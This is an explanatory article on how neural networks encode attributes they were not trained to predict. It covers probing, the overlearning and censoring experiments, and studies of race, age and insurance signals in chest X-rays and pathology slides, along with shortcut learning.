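# Models that silently learn attributes their designers never asked for

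## How a model comes to learn an attribute nobody asked for

Developers give a machine-learning model example inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to those answers. The developers ask for one thing, such as whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Yet researchers who examine the trained model can often work out the person's race from its internal numbers, and sometimes the person's identity. A fact that nobody supplied to the model or asked it to predict is a hidden attribute. Researchers have found hidden attributes in models that analyze X-rays, the way people walk, and text. These attributes matter for privacy, because people may not want them known, and for fairness, because decisions that rely on race or age are often unlawful.

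Most of the models concerned are classifiers. A classifier uses what is known about a case to guess something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Usually it computes a score first and answers yes when the score passes a threshold. The obvious way to evaluate it is by accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, but accuracy is misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of a rule that predicts that nobody will die in traffic next year, which is almost always right but useless. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1.0.

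Nearly all the models are neural networks, which work in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the final step computes the answer from the last list. That last list is the model's representation of the input. In a small face classifier it may have 64 entries, none with a predefined meaning. To find out whether they contain information about race, a researcher can train a probe, which is a second, much smaller classifier that predicts race from those numbers. She leaves the original model unchanged, runs it on a few thousand faces whose race she knows, and trains the probe on the 64 numbers recorded for each face. If the probe then predicts race better than chance on new faces, the representation contains information about race. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers, so its success means that the information is easy to extract.

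### Available, encoded, used

A report that a model "learned race" can mean any of three things. Race may be *available*, meaning that a model trained to predict it from the data can do so. Availability is a property of the data and does not depend on any other model. Race may be *encoded*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the representation of a model trained for a different task. Or race may be *used*, meaning that altering or removing the encoded race would change the model's output.

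If a model uses an attribute, it must encode it, and the input must contain it, because the model computes its representation from the input alone. But a model may not encode every attribute its input contains, or use every attribute it encodes.

A network may represent an available attribute only faintly, or not at all, because its capacity is limited and training can push information out. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on artificial pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. When a network learned to name one of these properties, the other two became harder to read from it than before training. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the network favoured colour, and shape became harder to read from some layers than before training. Shrinking a network can also weaken its record of an irrelevant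 attribute. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, planted an irrelevant letter in strings of text and shrank the network step by step from 600 internal units to 10. Performance on the main task held steady, while the probe for the irrelevant letter got worse.

People more often overlook the second gap, between what a model encodes and what it uses. Ravichander and colleagues tested it on a standard language task, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They trained one copy of the model on examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision, and a second copy on an equal number of ordinary examples. A probe recovered tense with 82.93% accuracy from the ordinary model and 82.79% from the past-tense model, compared with 50% for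 guessing. A high probe score for tense was therefore no evidence that the task required tense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of models, mentions that this can happen when a representation contains leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

The gap also appears when the encoded fact is the one the developers wanted. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used composite pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. In the most extreme version, every waterbird in the training data had water behind it and every landbird had land. This made the background a perfect shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but is unreliable elsewhere. On the combination of bird and background it handled worst, the trained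 network got only 38.4% right. On a plain grey background, the same network reached 94%. It had encoded the bird nearly as well as a network trained on bird-only pictures, but its final layer gave so much weight to the background that the bird often did not decide the answer. Retraining only the final layer, on a small set of pictures without the correlation, recovered much of the lost accuracy. In a related finding on language models, *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes have recovered the correct answer from a model's internal states when its output was false.

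To show that a model uses an attribute, a researcher has to alter or delete the attribute inside the model and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, an early language model. It deleted one linguistic property at a time, measured the effect on word prediction, and found that a property's probe score did not correlate with its importance to the task.

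Deletion can be incomplete, so an unchanged output is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't use the deleted property. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes using the same procedure on a model of the two-sentence task to delete the correct answer itself. Accuracy hardly changed, which makes no sense if the deletion was complete. Most likely the representation held the information redundantly and the procedure removed too little of it.

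Probes can also mislead, whether they fail or succeed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent, since a different probe might have found it, and that a successful probe may be detecting another feature that happened to correlate with the attribute in the probe's training data.

### How faint cues add up

A hidden attribute is often available to a model even when no single feature reveals it, though people tend to look for one that does, such as a postcode or first name.

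Suppose a group makes up 20% of a population, so the odds that a random person belongs to it are 1 to 4. Suppose also that there are five cues, each twice as likely to appear in a member of the group as in anyone else. A person who shows one cue has odds of 2 to 4 of belonging to the group, a probability of 33%. One cue therefore reveals little, since two out of three people who show it are outside the group. But if the cues are independent, each further one doubles the odds again. Two cues bring the probability to 50%, three to 67%, four to 80%, and all five to 89%.

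If each cue appears in 40% of the group and 20% of everyone else, only about one member in a hundred will show all five. Absent cues also count, because each one multiplies the odds of membership by three quarters. With a hundred such cues, a rule that counts how many a person shows and sets the threshold at 30 would classify about 99 people in 100 correctly. Browsing histories work this way. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. That correlation was far too small to classify anyone, but they add that a history of many visits, each weakly correlated in this way, makes classification feasible. Such a combination is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the attribute although no single part of it would.

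The arithmetic assumes that the cues are independent within each group, meaning that once we know which group a person belongs to, seeing one cue doesn't make another more or less likely. If the five cues were five pages of a single website that visitors always open together, the second to fifth pages would add nothing. The odds would double only once, giving a probability of 33%, and an analyst who doubled them five times would get 89%, which is far too high. Most real data lie between these cases, and the correct factor for each new cue is how much likelier it is in the group than outside it *among people who already show the earlier cues*.

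Dependence between cues can also make them more informative. Suppose two cues each appear in half of the group and half of everyone else. Members of the group have either both cues or neither, while everyone else has exactly one. Neither cue alone changes the odds that someone belongs to the group, but together they determine membership. A reviewer who checks the dataset one column at a time would pass both cues, but a neural network can respond to the combination.

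### Two reasons for encoding

Availability explains why a model *could* encode a hidden attribute. Why would it, when training rewards only the right answer to the question asked?

One reason a model learns an attribute nobody asked for is that the attribute helps with its task. If a disease is more common among older people, a model that estimates age when making a diagnosis will make fewer mistakes, so training will strengthen whatever produces the estimate. This can happen even if the data doesn't record age.

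A model can also learn an attribute that does not help with its task. To tell men's faces from women's, a network needs features that respond to the shape of a jaw, the texture of skin and the edge of a hairline. These features also differ between individuals and between populations, so a representation built from them also carries information about identity and race. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, allows for both reasons, noting that a useful representation may leak an attribute that correlates with the label, with input features relevant to the task, or with the structure of the population the data come from.

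If a model learns an attribute because the attribute predicts the label, a developer can collect data in which it no longer does. Balancing the data will not remove an attribute that the model picks up as a by-product of learning general features.

### The overlearning experiments

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) named the phenomenon "overlearning" and was the first to demonstrate it systematically. The term means that a model trained for a seemingly simple objective learns to recognise sensitive attributes that have no statistical correlation with that objective.

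Song and Shmatikov started with a privacy scheme called model partitioning. A phone runs the first layers of a network and sends only the resulting representation to a server, which computes the answer. The user's photograph never leaves the phone, and the representation is meant to contain little beyond what the task requires. Song and Shmatikov asked what someone at the server could do with that representation.

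Song and Shmatikov's attacker sees the representation but not the input. The attacker can also run the phone's half of the model on their own inputs, and has a set of examples with the hidden attribute marked, half the size of the training set. They pass these examples through the model, collect the representations, and train a classifier to predict the attribute from them. This classifier is a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with two layers of 256 and 128 units. Song and Shmatikov attacked the last layer before the output, where one would expect the representation to be most specific to the task. They reported the strength of the association between the label and the hidden attribute as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

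| Data | The model's task | Hidden attribute | Cramér's V | Guessing | Attack on last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (patient records) | Whether an index of mortality risk is above zero | Age, in nine bands | 0.149 | 16.00% | 32.52% |
| UTKFace (faces) | Gender | Race | 0.035 | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | Gender | Identity | 0.044 | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Places365 (scenes) | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 0.052 | 1.37% | 31.03% |
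| Twitter (tweets) | Author's age | Author | 0.134 | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| Yelp (reviews) | Review score | Author | 0.033 | 15.88% | 33.09% |
| PIPA (cropped heads) | Identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | not given | 68.50% | 87.95% |

The attack beat guessing in every case. The FaceScrub model was trained to assign one of two gender labels to 50-by-50-pixel pictures of 500 people, but the attack identified the right person from its last layer a third of the time.

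In FaceScrub, identity and gender are not independent, despite the low value of V, because each person has a fixed gender label. Knowing that a face is a woman's rules out every man. This effect is small here. With only the gender to go on, the best strategy is to name the most common man or woman, which would be right at most 2.84% of the time, twice the rate of guessing without it. The other thirty points of accuracy came from other information in the representation. UTKFace is a cleaner case because any race can occur with either gender and the measured association between them is close to zero.

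Song and Shmatikov also used UTKFace to train the gender classifier on faces of a single race. They then presented it with faces of four races and tried to infer race from its representation. Accuracy was 61.95% for the model trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian, against 62.18% for the model trained on the mixture. When all the training faces share one race, race cannot help to predict gender, and the model has no differences between races to learn from. Only the attacker's own examples had to include all four races. The first of the two reasons therefore cannot apply here, yet almost the whole effect remains. For faces, at least, the features used to predict gender appear to contain information about race as well.

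Song and Shmatikov also showed that one can repurpose such a model. They kept its early layers, attached a new output, and trained the result on a small set of examples of the hidden attribute, 2% to 10% the size of the original data. On FaceScrub, the repurposed gender model identified people up to 15 percentage points more accurately than a model trained from scratch on the same small set. On the patient records, the repurposed model did slightly worse at three of the five training-set sizes, although the paper describes its advantage as universal.

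### Censoring the representation, and undoing it

If a representation leaks race, the natural response is to train the model not to let it. Adversarial censoring, the best-known method, sets up a contest during training. Alongside the encoder $E$, which turns an input into a representation $z$, and the classifier $C$, which predicts the label $y$, the developer trains a discriminator $D$ whose only job is to predict the hidden attribute $s$ from $z$. The objective is

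$$\min_{E,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma \log p(s\mid z) - \log p(y\mid z)\big].$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to make the first term large, which means predicting $s$ well. It adjusts the encoder and classifier to make the whole expression small, which means predicting $y$ well while making $s$ as hard as possible for the discriminator to predict. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of hindering the discriminator relative to predicting $y$. Song and Shmatikov also tried an information-theoretic variant without a discriminator, which rewards information in $z$ about the label and penalises information about the attribute and about the input in general.

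On UTKFace, adversarial censoring reduced the attacker's accuracy at inferring race from 62.18% to 53.28%, still well above the 42.52% expected from guessing, and barely affected accuracy on the gender task (90.38% to 90.15%). On other datasets, the main task suffered much more. On Twitter, its accuracy fell from 76.22% to 57.97%, while the attacker's success at identifying the author fell only from 38.46% to 34.27%. On PIPA, main-task accuracy dropped from 77.34% to 52.02%, and to 29.64% with the information-theoretic variant. Raising $\gamma$ did not help. It damaged the main task on FaceScrub and Twitter for little or no gain, and made the attribute easier to infer on UTKFace and Yelp. Earlier work had reported better results from censoring, but had tested it with logistic regression, a weaker probe than the discriminator used in training. Song and Shmatikov gave the attacker a network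 of the same design as the discriminator.

An attacker can also try to reverse the censoring, which is called de-censoring. The attacker first trains their own uncensored model to predict race from pictures and records the internal features it produces for each one. Next, the attacker trains a translator to convert the censored representation of a picture into a close approximation of those features. A final probe then predicts race from the translator's output. On UTKFace, this raised accuracy from 53.28% to 59.38%, recovering about two thirds of what censoring had taken away. The translator's only input from each picture is the censored representation, so the race information must still have been there, in a form that the first probe had failed to use.

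Censoring worked in some of Song and Shmatikov's experiments with little harm to the main task, although they concluded that it either fails or harms the model. On Places365, the information-theoretic method cut the accuracy of inferring scene type from 31.03% to 2.29%, close to the 1.37% expected from guessing, and lowered main-task accuracy by only a point and a half. De-censoring raised the inference accuracy to at most 3.10%. Censoring an early layer of the FaceScrub model at moderate strength largely removed the advantage of converting it to recognise people, and lowered gender accuracy by 1.66 points. At full strength, it lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, leaving the classifier no better than guessing. Success depended heavily on the data and the settings, and a developer cannot know in advance whether the next attacker will have a better probe.

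### Why it happens, and what later work changed

To explain overlearning, Song and Shmatikov compared a network trained on the original task with one trained on the hidden attribute. Using a standard measure of similarity between representations, they found that the early layers of the two networks learned very similar features very early in training. On FaceScrub, even the late layers were similar. They conjectured that the complexity of the data is partly responsible. A gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people, which suggests that varied data lead a network to learn richer and more general features than the task requires. They also proposed that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks. For example, there may be no set of features that accurately predicts the gender of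 a face without also revealing race or identity, though the experiments do not prove this.

A model may contain an attribute it did not learn in training. Hermann and Lampinen ran their probes on untrained networks, with random numbers in every layer, and could read colour perfectly. In pictures of a large letter composed of small copies of another letter, a linear probe identified either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance is 4.3%. Training on one property then weakened the others without erasing them. These irrelevant attributes were already readable before training because the network held a scrambled copy of the input. Song and Shmatikov did not test an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of their 62.18%, if any, is due to training on gender. The distinction hardly matters for privacy, since an attacker can read the attribute either way, but it matters a good deal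 to anyone who takes a probe result as evidence of what was useful to the model.

Earlier training can have the same effect. Ravichander and colleagues started their language models from word vectors that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When they replaced these with random vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense in the simplest model fell from 83.74% to 60.14%. Most of what the probe detected had come from the vectors rather than the task. The same explanation may also apply to two rows of the table above, Places365 and PIPA, because Song and Shmatikov started from layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The face models for gender did not start from pretrained layers.

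The strongest later result on whether overlearning is intrinsic is a theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024). Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues objected that Song and Shmatikov had argued from observation, with one hidden attribute per task and a handful of censoring methods. They also noted that any useful system must reveal whatever can be inferred from the label itself. If people whom annotators call attractive are more often women, a service that predicts attractiveness leaks some information about gender even if it transmits only its prediction. A fair measure of overlearning therefore counts only what the representation reveals beyond what the label already does.

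The theorem applies when labels are uncertain, meaning that no input rules out any label, which is realistic for judgements such as whether a face is smiling. Suppose guessing gets the label right 50% of the time and using the representation raises this to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Then for some attribute, an ideal attacker who already knows the label becomes at least 1.8 times as likely to guess the attribute correctly after also seeing the representation. Roughly, a useful representation reveals more about the input than an uncertain label can account for, and one can always define an attribute from the remainder. This holds for any architecture or training method. If the input fully determines the label, the theorem no longer applies, and a model could in principle send only the label and leak nothing more.

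The theorem confirms overlearning in general, but it guarantees only that *some* attribute leaks. That attribute may be an arbitrary function of the pixels that no one has a word for, so the theorem doesn't show that a gender classifier must encode race. Stadler and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on about 13,000 face photographs, pairing twelve tasks with other labeled attributes. For every task, they found at least one attribute on which the attacker's gain exceeded the model's own gain on its task. For instance, a model trained to detect smiles helped to reveal whether a person was White. Censoring the worst leak for each task reduced that leak, but in every experiment the attacker could find another attribute on which its gain still exceeded the model's.

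## Race in medical images

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary neural networks to identify a patient's race from scans such as X-rays, with very few errors. Few people expected this, because radiologists do not learn to tell race from a scan and most believe that it is close to impossible.

Gichoya and colleagues gave the networks scans labelled with the patient's race and trained them to predict that label. The results therefore show that networks can learn to detect race from the images, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia encodes race or uses it in its diagnoses, although the researchers suggest in their discussion that diagnostic models do. They also mention an earlier model, built to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, that could not identify the patients' race.

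### How well the networks did

Gichoya and colleagues counted a model's prediction as correct if it matched the race the patient had reported. They define race as a social, political and legal construct, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Self-reported race correlates with many things besides ancestry, such as where people live, what work they do and how doctors treat them, and any of these might leave traces in a scan. The researchers included Asian, Black and White patients, but excluded Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently.

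Most of the data came from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). Smaller collections supplied chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. In an internal test, a network classified new patients from the collection it had trained on. In an external test, it classified patients from a different collection, which is harder because quirks in the first hospital's machines or procedures no longer help.

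| Images | Groups | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Asian, Black, White | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | Black, White | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram | Black, White | 0.81 | none |
| Neck X-ray | Black, White | 0.91 | none |
| Hand X-ray | Black, White | 0.87 | none |

The chest X-ray figures are for ResNet-34, a standard image network. The CT figures come from averaging the network's predictions over all the cross-sections in a patient's scan; the internal AUC from a single cross-section was 0.92. For hand X-rays, the article gives 0.87 in one table and 0.91 in another. Its summary lists 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammography, and describes this performance as "sustained under external validation conditions". This slightly overstates the results, since the top of the first two ranges and the only mammography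 figure come from internal tests.

The external results for chest X-rays are very strong. A network that had learned some peculiarity of a Boston hospital should do badly in Atlanta, and this one didn't. But the external tests cannot rule out a cause that American hospitals share. If Black patients across the country tend to be sicker by the time they have an X-ray, or more often have it taken in bed with a portable machine, a network could learn that in Boston and find it again in Atlanta.

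### The explanations that failed

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue the network was using. For each suspected proxy, they either tried to predict race from the proxy alone or removed it from the images and checked whether the network could still predict race.

Body build, breast density and disease labels all predicted race less accurately than the images did. Body mass index alone had an AUC of only 0.55, barely better than guessing, and within groups of similar body mass index the image networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99. On the mammograms, breast density alone scored 0.54 and density combined with age scored 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images. The patients' disease labels scored at most 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 in CheXpert. A combination of age, sex, disease and body habitus (general build) reached only 0.65 on the Emory data, and two more flexible methods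 did no better than the simple one.

These tests show that the recorded values cannot account for the result, but they do not rule out the underlying physical traits, which an image shows in much more detail. A chest X-ray shows where a person carries fat and muscle, which body mass index does not capture because it is computed only from height and weight. A network could therefore make good use of build to predict race, even though body mass index is nearly useless for this.

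The evidence on disease is harder to interpret. Among patients whose X-rays showed no abnormality, the AUC was 0.91 for Asian, 0.95 for Black and 0.94 for White patients, about the same as for everyone. So the network does not need visible disease to detect race. But when the researchers trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR in which each racial group had the same distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. The article lists this figure in a summary table but does not discuss it. If they equalised the groups by discarding images, the smaller training set could explain part of the fall. If not, the fall is the largest effect of any confounder they examined, and it is hard to reconcile with their summary's statement that the detection is "not due to proxies".

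Bone was another possible explanation, because Black patients have a higher average bone mineral density. Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest parts of each image, where bone shows up, and the AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert. They could not check whether some bone remained visible. Predicting race from the average brightness of different tissues gave an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

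The researchers next degraded the images. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps the broad areas of light and dark, and performance held up until the picture was badly blurred. A high-pass filter keeps only fine detail, and performance held up well past the point at which the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. Other damage lowered the AUC more, to between 0.74 and 0.80 for noisy images and between 0.64 and 0.72 for blurred ones.

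Finally, they tried to locate the cue. They divided each X-ray into nine rectangles and found that removing any one of them made little difference. A network given a single rectangle usually did almost as well as with the whole image, although some rectangles held little information about race. Images of the lungs alone gave worse results than images of everything except the lungs, and both gave worse results than the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions that seemed to matter most to a network's prediction, the AUC dropped but never below 0.67.

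The information about race is evidently spread over the image and highly redundant. The patch tests do not rule out a simple cause, because a property of the whole picture, such as its contrast or the way software has sharpened it, would also appear in every patch.

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2020) had reached a very different result, an AUC of only 0.66 for race (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79) on chest X-rays of 1,296 patients at one institution. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the low score. Jabbour's team had first trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and then adjusted only the final layers on their own images. This largely restricts a network to features it already has, so the test is more like probing an existing network than training one to identify race. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it,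 since Gichoya's team had no access to Jabbour's images and Jabbour's team did not run the race test on the public collections.

Gichoya was candid about where this left matters. "We don't know how the machines are detecting race," she told Emory University's news service.

### Grey levels and machine settings

Later researchers have found some of what the 2022 study missed. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, including Gichoya, tested how well race can be predicted from an X-ray's grey levels alone. They took 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from three American academic health centres and MIMIC-CXR, and calculated the percentage of each image's pixels at each of 255 levels of grey. These percentages record how much of the image is dark or bright but not where, so they don't show the ribs, heart or lungs.

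A method that combines many small decision trees predicted from these numbers alone whether a patient was Black or of another race, with an AUC of 0.77. When the comparison included only Black and White patients, the AUC on the full data was 0.70.

Part of the 0.77 probably reflects the hospital rather than the patient. On MIMIC-CXR alone, the same method scored 0.60 for Black patients against all others. Before the researchers controlled for machine settings, the best score on the images of any one academic centre was 0.73. Pooling raised the score, probably because Black patients account for 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images but 40% of the rest. A classifier that detected only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore score 0.63 on the pooled data. Hospitals process their images differently, so grey levels may well indicate where an image came from.

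Burns and colleagues got a cleaner estimate from Emory images taken with a single model of machine, which they also split into four bands of body mass index. The best tree-based results for distinguishing Black patients from all others in these images were between 0.65 and 0.68. A neural network given the grey levels of single-machine images scored 0.75 when the researchers also fixed the X-ray tube voltage. That figure is hard to rely on, because the score was only 0.40, worse than guessing, when they fixed the exposure as well. Networks given the full single-machine images scored 0.99.

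If each cue produced scores that followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the cues were independent, it would take about ten cues with an AUC of 0.77, or about 25 with an AUC of 0.68, to reach 0.99 together. Grey levels carry some real signal, but only a small part of what the networks find. In the Emory images and others, Black patients had on average more pixels in a dark range that includes skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone. These differences have causes of their own, which could include body build and the machine's settings.

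*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024, *Nature Communications*) examines how choices made in taking an image, such as whether the beam passes through the patient from the back or the front, affect a model's recognition of race. Gichoya and colleagues had noted that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's finding casts doubt on that assumption. If technicians image patients of different races under different conditions on average, a network can learn those conditions.

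A setting can influence the predictions even if little of the signal depends on it, however, and there is good evidence that the settings researchers have controlled are not essential. Gichoya's networks still worked when trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment. Burns and colleagues fixed the machine model, the tube voltage and the exposure, separately and together, and their full-image networks stayed at about 0.99. Neither team controlled everything that can vary, and uncontrolled factors such as how a technician positions the patient or how software crops and brightens the image could still matter a good deal.

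*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to causes outside the body. The researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients. They then selected White and Asian patients whose race the network predicted with more than 95% confidence, and compared the two groups' X-rays using a system that describes differences between sets of images in words. It described mainly differences in procedure and context, and few in anatomy. This evidence is too weak to establish the conclusion, because the network may not use the differences the system described, and the system is likely to miss faint changes in texture that have no name.

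*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), by contrast, found a possible anatomical cue. The study altered X-rays to make a classifier more confident that the patient was Black, then compared the images. As confidence rose, the ribs, shoulder blades, upper arm bones and vertebrae stood out more. But exposure and image processing also affect how clearly bones stand out, and Gichoya's networks had performed well even with the brightest regions clipped. Several partial cues are known, but no one has shown that together they account for a score of 0.98.

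### Tissue under the microscope

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and they also do not expect the tissue to show a patient's race or age. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for race, age and sex in 1.3 million scanned slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York.

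Probes trained on the representations of a general-purpose pathology model had an AUC, averaged over organs, of 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. Unlike the tests by Gichoya's team, these probes can show that a model encodes an attribute, as well as that the attribute is available in the images.

The AUCs varied widely by organ. For race, the AUC was 0.79 in skin, 0.78 in the stomach and only 0.53 in the pancreas. Sex was easiest to predict from stomach tissue, with an AUC of 0.97. Giving each racial group equal weight in training lowered the average AUC for race by only 0.02. In skin, models trained on groups of patients with similar diagnoses still reached an AUC of 0.73 for race. The skin result has a plausible biological explanation, because earlier work by the same team traced some of the signal to the epidermis, which contains pigment.

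Using a single health system is an advantage here because Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally. Many other pathology studies rely on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with contributions from many institutions. Those institutions treat different mixes of patients, and their slides look distinctive even after standard colour correction. A model can therefore identify where a slide came from and use that to infer something about the patient's likely race.

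A team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School started instead with errors in diagnosis. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that the team tested four pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer, in a study published in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025. In about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, accuracy differed between groups defined by race, gender or age. For instance, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

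Yu attributes the reported gaps to the models extracting demographic information from the slides and relying on it. The gaps are consistent with that explanation but could have other causes. The team found that some groups supplied fewer training slides and that some cancers are rarer in some groups. Either can make a model perform worse for a group even if the model can't recognise that group. According to the team, the models also seem to detect the effects of mutations that drive cancer and treat them as signs of a particular cancer type, which leads to mistakes in populations where those mutations are less common. A model that does this is relying on the tumour's biology and may never infer anyone's race.

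The team also retrained the models to distinguish cancer types while giving less weight to differences between demographic groups. This reduced the gaps by about 88%.

### Insurance, from a normal chest X-ray

A scan can contain information about attributes that aren't physical, such as a patient's health insurance. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2025), Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues trained networks to predict whether American patients had private insurance or one of the two main public programmes. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, and Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Insurance type is therefore a rough proxy for wealth, but also for age.

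Age had confounded earlier attempts to predict insurance type from X-rays. Jabbour and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.70, but their network appeared to rely mainly on joints and the edges of bones, so they suspected it was estimating age. A team led by Jason Adleberg at Mount Sinai achieved 0.709 in a study that included older patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI finds there's more on chest x-rays than meets the eye*. Age and insurance type are closely related. In the hospital data behind *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of people with Medicare, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance.

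Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore excluded everyone aged 65 or over. They also kept only frontal images with no abnormal finding and no medical devices, which left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert. Their best network scored 0.70 at predicting the insurance labels on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert, and two other designs scored between 0.61 and 0.67. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, all three scored about 0.50, so the training procedure alone did not produce the result.

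They then asked whether the networks were predicting insurance simply by inferring race, age or sex. Given all three attributes from the patients' records, the best of five methods predicted insurance with an AUC of 0.59. In the MIMIC-CXR training set, 44% of White patients had private insurance, compared with 27% of Black patients, so race in particular seemed a likely proxy. But a network trained on White patients alone still scored 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR, and 0.65 on CheXpert, which had only about 2,500 images of White patients to train on.

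That is good evidence against race as the main route but weaker evidence against age, because the records-based methods received age in three broad bands, the last covering 50 to 64, while a network can estimate age from an X-ray much more precisely. The network may also have detected the effects of serious long-term illness. Americans under 65 generally qualify for Medicare only through a disability or kidney failure, so some of the "normal" X-rays in the public group come from people with such illnesses.

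As with race, the signal was spread across the image. Blacking out any one of nine squares gave an AUC between 0.65 and 0.67, compared with 0.67 for the same network with the full image. Using only one square gave between 0.59 and 0.64, and the upper part of the chest was more informative than the lower. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues think much of the signal probably comes from the body itself, as a result of years of poor nutrition, stress and limited care. Their main argument is that differences between hospitals cannot be responsible, because results were best on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one hospital. But MIMIC-CXR also supplied almost six times as many training images, and a single hospital has many machines and wards. The researchers concede that positioning and exposure remain plausible explanations. They did not test whether insurance status affects a model's diagnoses.

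### Beer, beans and biology

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily a network can produce such a result by setting it an absurd task. They trained a small standard network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans. The X-rays, more than 25,000 of them according to Medical Economics, came from a large American study of arthritis. The network scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The beer score is higher than any score Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues obtained for insurance.

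No one thinks eating refried beans leaves a mark on the knee. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on the language people use about AI, cites the bean result alongside a warning that networks can find chance patterns even in random numbers. Chance patterns are less worrying, though, because they disappear when a researcher tests the network on new patients. Hill and colleagues link the predictions to confounders, which do not disappear and include differences in X-ray equipment (Medical Independent, 2025).

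In a hypothetical example, two clinics with different machines each X-ray 100 patients. At the first clinic 60 patients avoid beans, and at the second 30 do, perhaps because the clinics are in different parts of the country. A network that can only distinguish the machines will give every patient from the first clinic a higher score, and its AUC for predicting who avoids beans will be 0.65. It will perform just as well on new patients, as long as they come from the same two clinics.

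A misleading cue can also be part of the body. If men drink more beer than women, and a knee X-ray reveals sex, a network can predict beer drinking from real anatomy. A researcher who then studied the joint for effects of beer would be looking for something that isn't there. Hill and colleagues found that they could not remove such shortcuts simply by preprocessing the images, and they argue for a higher standard of proof for claims that a network has detected a new medical attribute in an image.

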